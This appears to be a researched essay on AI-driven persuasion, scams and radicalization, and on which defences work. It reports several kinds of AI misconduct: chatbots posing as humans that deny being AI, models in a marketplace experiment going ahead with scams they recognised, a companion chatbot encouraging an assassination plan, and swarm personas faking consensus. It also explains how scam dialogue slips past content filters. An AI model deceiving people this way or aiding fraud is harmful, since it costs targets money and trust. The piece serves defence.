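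The posts also had a lot of competition. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed carried about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before and after the campaign. People with more Russian posts in their feeds didn't detectably change their opinions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Because a study that is too small can miss a real effect, the researchers also calculated that they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of their 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarization.

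They estimate a shift in votes of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. They compare the 0.78 points with his margin in Wisconsin, which was almost the same size. But Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, which is well inside the interval. The study makes it unlikely that the Twitter posts decided the election, but does not quite rule it out.

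Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period. In October 2017 and again in November, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They used data from Twitter to identify people who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by following one or liking a post that mentioned one.

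The main comparison showed no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including feelings about the opposing party, positions on political issues and the accounts people followed. However, only 44 people had interacted with the agency for the first time between the surveys, so this comparison could detect only fairly large effects. A longer comparison included 213 such people, 67 of whom had interacted at least three times. It also showed no effect, but it measured only how liberal or conservative people said they were. As in 2016, the people most likely to encounter the agency's accounts were already strongly partisan.

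Neither study was an experiment, and people choose whom to follow. Still, their findings agree with each other and fit the many studies that find tiny effects from political advertising. The agency's Twitter posts probably changed few votes.

### What these studies could have missed

The studies are much less informative about rare, strong effects. If the campaign had radicalized 1 in 100,000 of the 32 million people who could have seen it, that would be 320 people nationwide. About 940 of the people Eady and colleagues surveyed had Russian posts in their feeds, so the chance that the sample included even one of the 320 would be less than 1%.

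Including one person who had changed wouldn't have helped much, because one person barely affects an average. The researchers also measured opinions and votes, which are the right outcomes for studying an election but not for studying recruitment. Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the agency's accounts got some American activists to attend rallies. A few dozen people at a rally could be a success for an operator, but neither survey would detect them.

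Influence can also reach people who never see the original posts. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) describes a simulation of a social network in which people are more likely to adopt a belief from someone who already resembles them. A very active bot changed its direct contacts so much that they no longer resembled their friends and stopped influencing them. A less active bot changed its contacts slowly, so they could still pass its beliefs on to their friends, and those beliefs eventually spread further.

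If Twitter users who saw Russian posts influenced users who didn't, comparing the two groups would understate the campaign's effect. The simulation by Keijzer and Mäs shows only that this is possible. It relies on their assumptions about how people influence one another, and real friends may not pass on a bot's beliefs so readily.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign may have had its greatest influence indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked, which damaged their trust in elections.

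### Would AI swarms do better?

In January 2026, 22 researchers argued in *Science* that AI could overcome the limits of human-run campaigns. Their paper, *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

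According to the paper, volume and tailoring are likely to arrive together. A swarm of thousands of invented people could join many communities, learn how each one talks, and stay for months. It could also make an opinion look popular by repeating it in different words across groups that seem unconnected. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others appear to hold it, so the swarm might influence them even if no single persona is persuasive.

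Some of these abilities already exist. The network of fake dating apps described earlier ran thousands of AI personas at once. However, members of a political forum may be less willing to talk to strangers than people on a dating app.

The evidence that swarms would change many minds is weaker. The paper attributes part of the Russian agency's poor results to the cost and slowness of human labour. But the agency's posts also mostly reached people who already agreed, and cheaper labour would not have fixed that. If ten times as many posts had spread in the same way, the average feed would have carried 40 a day, well below the 106 from national news organisations, and 1% of users would still have received 70% of the exposures.

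A swarm would have to reach different people, and tailoring could matter most for this. Personalising the arguments added little in the political experiments described earlier. Tailoring a persona so that a new community accepts it could add much more, because it would expand the audience, but nobody has measured this. Laboratory trials also usually pair each person with a single persuader, so they don't test manufactured agreement, and their results are only a rough guide to what a swarm could do.

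The paper also predicts that swarms could run millions of small experiments on their messages and keep whatever works. How much they could learn depends on how common the desired result is. Suppose an operator wants to know whether one message gets 50% more responses than another. If about 1% of people respond to the weaker message, the operator needs roughly 8,000 people per message to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 1 in 10,000 respond, the operator needs nearly 800,000 per message.

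The operator of a swarm could therefore quickly learn which messages get clicks and replies, but would learn very slowly which ones produce a rare action. The operator could use clicks as a proxy, but in the petition experiments described earlier, the methods that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. For an act as rare as political violence, no operator could collect enough successes to improve the message by trial and error.

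The paper describes its predictions as conditional. It predicts that platform design and commercial incentives will affect how much harm swarms do, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets. It also describes a harm that requires no persuasion, in which thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician until that person withdraws from public life. Volume clearly matters in that case, but it is all directed at one target.

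### A chatbot and a plan to kill the Queen

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, an AI "girlfriend" he had created on the companion app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

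Accounts of the case partly support both the view that the chatbot found a committed attacker and the view that it created one. Chail said he had thought about the assassination since adolescence and had told only Sarai, Medicine Hat News reported. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians at Amritsar. But prosecutors argued that he hadn't decided to act on the idea until he shared it with Sarai, according to Gizmodo.

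His mental health complicates the question further. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes conflicting psychiatric evidence about Chail's state of mind in the months before the crime. The judge concluded that he had lost touch with reality and become psychotic. In that condition, he might have found encouragement in almost anything, but he might also have abandoned the plan if the only one he confided in had objected.

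The case shows that a chatbot can encourage someone who is planning an attack, and that the person may go ahead. This can happen without an operator, since Chail created Sarai himself and nobody deployed it to recruit him. In terms of the harm identity, the case concerns what happens once a susceptible person is talking to a bot. It doesn't show how many such people a recruiter could reach.

One case can't establish a rate either. Even if investigators knew how many people used companion apps and were certain that Chail's was the only case, it would be statistically compatible with an expected number of cases anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a 200-fold range. More cases would narrow the range, but only if investigators looked for them the same way every time. Police who routinely search suspects' phones for chatbot conversations will find more of them, whether or not chatbots are causing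 more attacks.

Court cases also leave out people who told a chatbot about a violent plan and then dropped it, including any whom the chatbot dissuaded. To judge whether chatbots increase violence overall, researchers would need to follow everyone who disclosed such plans, including those who did not act on them.

### Why a recruiter has the easier search

A great many people who never attack anyone show the same warning signs as those who do. After an attack, though, the signs often look obvious, and people ask why the authorities didn't act on them.

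The illustrative country above has 50 million adults and 100 people who will commit political violence in the next year. The table shows what would happen if the authorities screened everyone. The weakest screen performs about as well as a risk factor with a correlation of 0.5, and the other two perform much better.

| Screen (illustrative) | Attackers flagged | Other people flagged | Attackers among those flagged |
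|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 50% of attackers and 10% of others | 50 | 5,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flags 50% of attackers and 1% of others | 50 | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of others | 90 | 50,000 | 1 in 560 |

If an officer needed a week to investigate each flagged person, the middle screen would occupy 10,000 officers for a year. They would investigate half a million innocent people and still miss half of the attackers. Even with the best screen in the table, more than 99% of the people flagged would be innocent.

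False alarms waste time, and Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that high rates of them can also stigmatise whole communities and make counter-radicalization work seem less legitimate. They also note that risk-assessment tools often give every factor the same weight, although some are much more strongly related to radicalization than others.

A recruiter faces the same low base rate but doesn't have to identify anyone in advance. Suppose a message reaches 10 million people, of whom 20 would eventually do what the recruiter wants. If 5,000 people reply, including all 20, self-selection has raised the proportion of such people from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 250. A bot could then talk to all 5,000 for about $1,000, assuming each conversation costs 20 cents, as a completed romance scam did in the simulations described earlier.

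The recruiter can also still succeed after losing most of the 20, whereas each attacker the authorities miss may kill someone. The authorities mostly have to work from records, which contain the social and demographic facts that predict radicalization worst. People are more likely to reveal in conversation how they justify violence.

This advantage has a limit, because some of the people who reply may be undercover officers or informants. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 are, or 1 in 500. They will act like eager recruits at every stage, so the recruiter's screening won't remove them. By the end, the recruiter has 30 promising people, a third of whom work for the authorities. If the recruiter picks five at random, the chance that at least one works for the authorities is about 89%.

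For a group that meets its recruits, gives them money or tells them about other members, mistaking one informant for a recruit could end the operation. Reaching more people won't help if the number of informants grows along with that of real recruits. An operator who only wants a stranger to act alone risks much less, since an informant may learn nothing except the name of a disposable account. Cheap persuasion at volume is therefore better suited to inciting isolated individuals than to building an organisation.

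## Choosing defences against high-volume persuasion

A defence against AI persuasion can reduce the number of people an operator reaches, raise the cost per contact, lower the share of contacted people who are viable targets, lower the conversion rate, or limit the loss per victim. Some of these changes mostly hurt operators who rely on volume, while others hurt skilled operators just as much.

Suppose a weak operator converts 1 person in 10,000 and spends 1.5 cents on each conversation, while a strong one converts 1 in 100 and spends $1. Both pay $85 for an account that reaches 1,000 people before the platform closes it. Each victim then costs the weak operator $1,000 and the strong one about $109. If the platform starts closing accounts after 50 people, those costs rise to about $17,000 and $270. If each victim brings in $2,000, the weak operator now loses money, while the strong one's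 profit per victim falls only from about $1,890 to $1,730.

Limiting what a victim can lose affects bots and human persuaders similarly. Suppose payment controls cut the gain per victim from $2,000 to $200. A bot that loses five cents on each non-viable target could previously break even by pursuing everyone if 1 person in 40,000 was viable, and would now need 1 in 4,000. A human who loses $20 on each non-viable target would need 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 101.

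### Limits that exist without new policy

In 2023 Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people worried too much about chatbot propaganda. He could imagine bots arguing with people in their replies, or posing as friends for months and occasionally slipping propaganda into otherwise good posts, but he expected this to happen rarely, if at all. His reasons can now be checked against three years of events.

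One well-known blogger thought people already had good defences against strangers. He hears from many people who want his friendship and support, and he ignores nearly all of them. He engages with people he knows, people his community vouches for, and people who have said something interesting. The evidence on politics fits his view well. When researchers used Meta adverts to offer Americans $1 to talk to a political chatbot, fewer than 1% of those who saw the adverts sent it two messages.

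Fraud can work even when few people respond. About 3% of people who received phishing messages in England and Wales replied or clicked on a link. At that rate, an operator who contacts a million people still gets about 30,000 responses. People also lower their guard in places where they hope to meet someone. Nearly 60% of Americans who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 said it had started on social media, according to SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026).

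Alexander also expected platforms to verify their users once bots threatened to drive people away. Platforms could ask for identity documents, rely on Google or Facebook to vouch for long-established accounts, or charge a fee. He reasoned that a bot operator could pay for one account but not for thousands, and that moderators would notice a single account that messaged thousands of people.

Anthropic traced a dating-app network with about 4,700 personas to China. At $85 an account, those personas would have cost about $400,000 on someone else's platform, but the operators had built their own apps. Verification by honest platforms can't prevent that, so stopping such networks falls to whoever decides which apps people can download.

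Alexander next argued that people would punish anyone they caught. He wrote that if a friend of a year turned out to be a chatbot working for Pepsi, he would never buy another can. The outcry over the University of Zurich's secret Reddit experiment suggests that organisations with reputations do face this risk. But a fraudster who uses an invented name and disappears after the last payment has no reputation to lose.

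Bots should also crowd each other out, because people have room for only so many online friends. This limits what each operator can gain. It probably protects politics, where a propagandist has to compete with news, campaigns and other operators' bots. It offers less protection against fraud, because a lonely person with room for five online friends isn't safer when several fraudsters compete for those places.

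Alexander's best prediction, made almost as an afterthought, was that most of these bots would promote cryptocurrency scams. Romance-baiting scams typically end in a fake cryptocurrency investment, and the largest automated operations described so far were fraudulent. He offered this as a reason to worry less about politics, and it is a good one. It also means that the harm has come from fraud, which can succeed even when only a tiny fraction of the people targeted fall for it.

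He gave a 95% chance that in 2030 fewer than 10% of his readers would report having had a good friend for over a month who was, or probably was, secretly a chatbot. That may well come true, but many people could still be deceived. If 1% of a country's 50 million adults had such a friend, that would be 500,000 people.

### Checking accounts and holding payments

Checking who someone is and checking what they are about to do protect people in different ways. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) simulates a data market in which one fraudulent seller can cheat several buyers at once. The average fraud had 1.2 victims with identity checks, shared fraud records and inspection before each trade, and 3.0 without the inspection. Removing the identity checks instead barely changed the figure (1.1), because they mainly reduced the number of fraudulent sellers. A friendship is much harder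 to inspect than data, but the two kinds of check probably play similar roles against persuasion-based fraud. Account checks make it harder to reach people, and a payment check can stop a fraud that has already got through.

Banks need time to check a payment for fraud. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia warns that many controls still assume an attack will take hours or days. Money in older wire frauds typically moved over two to three days, but an attack using a faked voice or video can be over in minutes. Holding the payment gives the bank more time to check it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

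Holds also inconvenience honest customers, and the base rate determines how many. Suppose 1 in 10,000 payments to new recipients is a scam, and a bank handles 10 million such payments. A check that flags 80% of the scams and 1% of the rest would hold 800 fraudulent payments and about 100,000 honest ones. The average romance-scam victim at Lloyds recently lost £4,078, according to SmarterArticles. If each of the 800 payments were that large and the bank stopped them all, it would save about £3.3 million, or £33 for every honest payment it delayed. The policy would be worthwhile if a delay cost the average honest customer less than that. If half the victims insisted on paying anyway, the saving per delayed honest payment would fall to about £16.

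Some victims insist on paying even after a warning. In Singapore, a law in force since July 2025 lets police order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can renew it. This should help most against skilled persuaders, whose victims are the least likely to listen to a warning. But it is intrusive, because the police are overruling adults about their own money, and they will sometimes be wrong. A good test of the policy would be how many people still send the money once the order ends.

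Reimbursement returns money to the victim without taking any from the fraudster. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms normally split the bill, so the receiving firm has a reason to look for mule accounts, which could eventually reduce the fraudster's takings.

In 2025, the first full year of the British reimbursement rule, romance-fraud losses across UK Finance's members rose by 23% to £39.2 million. The rule evidently didn't stop romance fraud from growing, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would have grown faster without the rule. Some of the rise may also come from increased reporting, because victims who expect a refund have more reason to report a scam.

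A falling average loss can make a bank's controls look more effective than they are. SmarterArticles reports that romance-scam reports to Lloyds rose by 24% in the year to August 2026, while the average loss fell by 20%, so total losses barely changed. Reports from people aged 18 to 24 rose by 59%. Younger people usually have less to lose, so the average would have fallen even if no payment check had worked.

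### Warnings, training and a second opinion

Training is supposed to reduce the number of viable targets. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, write that the evidence for public awareness campaigns is limited, partly because people misjudge their own vulnerability or lack the motivation to follow advice. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 British adults, 91% of those aged 18 to 24 were confident that they could spot a fake request for personal information, but only 27% said they would always check an unexpected contact, compared with more than 60% of those over 55. Training could do harm if it makes people more confident but no more likely to check.

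Warnings seem to work better against scams with a predictable story. In the UK Finance figures described earlier, police and bank impersonation cases fell sharply while romance scams rose. One plausible reason is that a bank can describe the police story in a sentence, and a customer who hears it from a scammer will recognise it. To heed a warning about romance fraud, a customer has to doubt someone they have talked to for weeks. If this explanation is right, warnings work best against an operator who sends everyone the same story, and will be less effective against a bot that can change its story.

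Tan and colleagues tried to tailor warnings to the conversation. Their system uses a language model to predict what a scammer might write next and shows the prediction privately to the user. If the stranger's messages keep resembling these predictions, the user has reason to be suspicious, because the predictions would look out of place in an honest conversation. The system also gives a running score and explains its reasoning. It improved people's ability to recognise scams, particularly fake job offers. But the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from AI, so an average improvement could overstate how many victims such a tool would save.

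A friend or relative may do better than a warning, because they haven't spent weeks talking to the scammer. A second opinion should therefore be especially useful against skilled persuasion. Scammers seem to recognise this, because they try to isolate their victims. The caller who defrauded Helen, the Lloyds customer described earlier, did this, and scam compounds start isolating promising targets by moving them to private messaging apps.

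Telling people to consult someone is weak advice if the scammer has already told them not to. A bank could ask customers to name a trusted person in advance, and contact that person before releasing an unusual payment. Helen handed over gold repeatedly for months, so there were several chances to intervene. The adviser could also be a chatbot, since mainstream models seem more likely than people to warn that an investment is a fraud. Neither measure helps someone who has nobody to name and won't consult a chatbot. In some documented cases, bank staff tried to talk customers out of a suspicious transfer and failed.

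Density also depends on whom the operator can find. Measures that stop criminals from trading lists of past victims, or data brokers from selling personal details, would reduce the advantage of a well-chosen list. They would do much less against an operator who messages everyone and waits for replies.

### Wasting a scammer's time

Scambaiters answer scam messages while posing as victims. In Herley's model they are extra false positives, and their value as a defence depends on how much they reduce the scammer's profit.

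*Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyses a system that corresponded with real email scammers for five months, writing to 2,638 addresses they had used. A language model drafted the replies, and a person approved each message before it went out. Staff could also edit the drafts for 34 days, which were either the end of the operation or a separate phase.

The scammers replied in 1,285 cases. About half of the other addresses no longer worked. Scammers revealed a mule account in 466 conversations, or 18% of all the addresses and about a third of those that got a reply. Half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days. When staff could edit the drafts, the average time to a disclosure fell from 8.9 days to 3.8, but the share of contacts that produced one was almost the same.

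The system wasted less of scammers' time than its size suggests. They sent it 9,320 messages, which would have taken about 780 hours to write at five minutes each, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person. In a compound with 260 people handling early conversations, that is only about three hours each, although the same software could run many more conversations.

Wasting a scammer's time is almost pointless if the scammer is a bot. In the earlier example of the absurd email, a human scammer made a profit of $800,000 after paying $20 for each dead end, so another 40,000 convincing decoys would wipe out the profit. If each dead end cost a bot's operator five cents, the same decoys would take only $2,000 from a profit of about $1 million, and wiping it out would require about 20 million decoys. The defender also has to pay for the computing behind each decoy conversation, which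 costs much less than a human scammer's labour but about as much as running the scammer's bot.

Mule accounts are worth the same to scammers whether a person or a bot writes the messages. If every disclosure in the five-month trial had cost the scammers an account worth $200, each decoy that got a reply would have cost them about $73 on average, far more than any bot saves on conversation. Siadati and colleagues passed the details to banks and authorities, but 466 is the number of disclosures, so the number of different accounts and the money saved could both be much lower than it suggests. The scammers were also presumably mostly human. A bot might disclose account details more carelessly, or its operator might withhold them until a better screen had removed the decoys.

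### What a model can decline to do

The company that runs a model can train it not to take part in fraud. The model might refuse the task, warn the target, or keep talking but decline the harmful step. In Squire's marketplace experiment, different models did each of these, so she recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money instead of just counting refusals.

She also noticed that models which recognised the scam and went ahead had often checked whether they were being honest, rather than what the buyer could lose. Checking what the buyer could lose seems a better safeguard, because a seller that sincerely intends to deliver furniture it doesn't have can still cost the buyer $70.

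Safeguards that work most of the time are weaker against high-volume persuasion than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 protected the buyer in most of its conversations, yet each payment it obtained cost only about 13 cents in model use. If four out of five attempts fail, each success is five times as expensive, but this hardly matters when an attempt costs a cent or two. The greater risk to an operator is that repeated attempts will get the account banned, so safeguards work better when the provider also watches for patterns across conversations.

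Gressel and colleagues found that commercial content filters missed romance-baiting dialogue because they screen for harmful messages, and each message in these conversations looked benign. For example, a scammer might ask how someone slept, as any affectionate person would. Cruder frauds contain threats or demands that a filter can recognise. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes another system for engaging real scammers, likewise reports that the scammers relied mostly on liking and rapport, and far less often on authority, threats or urgency.

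Detecting this kind of scam requires following the whole relationship. Gressel and colleagues propose looking for warning signs such as intimacy that grows very quickly, followed by talk of money. That should work on a dating platform with access to the entire conversation, but it will work less well for a model's provider if the operator moves the target elsewhere or has a human closer bring up the investment.

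Users can't rely on asking whether they are talking to an AI, either. Gressel and colleagues put direct questions such as "Are you a bot?" to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had instructions to pose as a person. No model admitted to being an AI in any trial. One volunteer in the week-long chat experiment grew suspicious and asked their chat partner about AI, then accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, but that would be too late for someone who had already paid.

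Open-weight models limit how much these safeguards can do, because operators can run them privately and remove the safeguards. Even perfect safeguards on closed models would barely reduce the volume of persuasion, but they would deny operators the extra skill of the best systems, which is still worthwhile. If the best closed model converted 1.5 times as many people as the best open one, criminals who had to use the open model would convert a third fewer people.

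### Trust, verification and what defences cost

*When Trust Attracts Fraud*, by the economists Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen (2026), opens with the claim that "Trust can attract fraud when it delays verification", as SmarterArticles reports. Their model is about sellers and markets, but the same idea can help explain where romance fraudsters go.

In an invented example, a fraudster can take £200 a day from a group until somebody checks. One group checks after 5 days and loses £1,000, while a more trusting group checks after 30 days and loses £6,000. If it costs £2,000 to win a group's confidence, only the trusting group is worth attacking. Its trust makes attacks on it more frequent as well as more damaging. If AI cuts the cost of winning confidence to £500, both groups become worth attacking.

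A routine check on day 5 would cut the trusting group's losses to £1,000 and make it no more attractive a target than the other group, without its members having to become suspicious of everyone. The check could be a bank's question before the first large transfer, or a platform's review of an account before it can message strangers. A routine check is also less insulting than one that singles people out. But a "verified" badge could backfire if criminals can buy verified accounts, because users who see the badge may put off checking for themselves.

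Distrust does harm that fraud statistics leave out. *Trust Busting* measured some of this harm after the collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in the United States. Investors in communities with more exposure to the fraud withdrew money from investment advisers and put more into bank deposits. Advisers in these places were also more likely to close, even though they hadn't committed the fraud. Those who offered services that build trust had smaller withdrawals. A society that eliminated fraud by trusting nobody would probably lose more than it saved. According to INTHEBLACK, the former regulator Dan Davies suggests that fraud can be a sign that trust is expanding.

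Alexander also expected people to become warier of friendly strangers. He once nearly blocked an attractive woman who wanted to be friends on Facebook, but then she mentioned reading his blog, and they had a good conversation. Now that a bot can easily say it has read someone's blog, he would expect to block more people like her. He worried more about companies and governments using bots as an excuse to take away people's privacy than about nobody finding a solution. Checking the identity behind every account would hamper operators who need thousands of accounts, but it would also expose people with good reasons to be anonymous.

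| Defence | What it changes | Works better against | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring strangers | People reached | Volume | About 3% of phishing recipients replied or clicked | Fewer chance friendships |
| Account checks and rate limits | Cost per contact | Volume | IDs cost scam workers $70–$100 (Gressel and colleagues) | Privacy and anonymity |
| Restricting sales of personal data and victim lists | Density | Chosen targets | Illustrative: a good list multiplied victims by 1,000 | Less data for honest marketing |
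| Warnings about a known story | Conversion | Volume with a fixed story | British police and bank impersonation cases fell about 80% in four years | People may learn to ignore them |
| Second opinion before paying | Conversion | Skill | Indirect: scammers isolate their victims | Some loss of independence |
| Payment holds and police orders | Loss per victim | Both | Illustrative: worthwhile if a delay costs honest customers under £33 each | Wrongly blocked payments |
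| Reimbursement | Loss per victim, by moving it to payment firms | Both | British romance-fraud losses still rose 23% in the first full year | Payment firms bear the losses |
| Decoys that waste time | Cost per contact | Human scammers | About 780 hours in five months, at five minutes a message | Little effect on bots |
| Decoys that find mule accounts | Cost of moving the money | Both | About a third of scammers who replied revealed one (Siadati and colleagues) | Staff time and legal oversight |
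| Safeguards on closed models | Conversion | Skill | All completed runs in *Cheap Date?* used open models | Refusals of honest requests |
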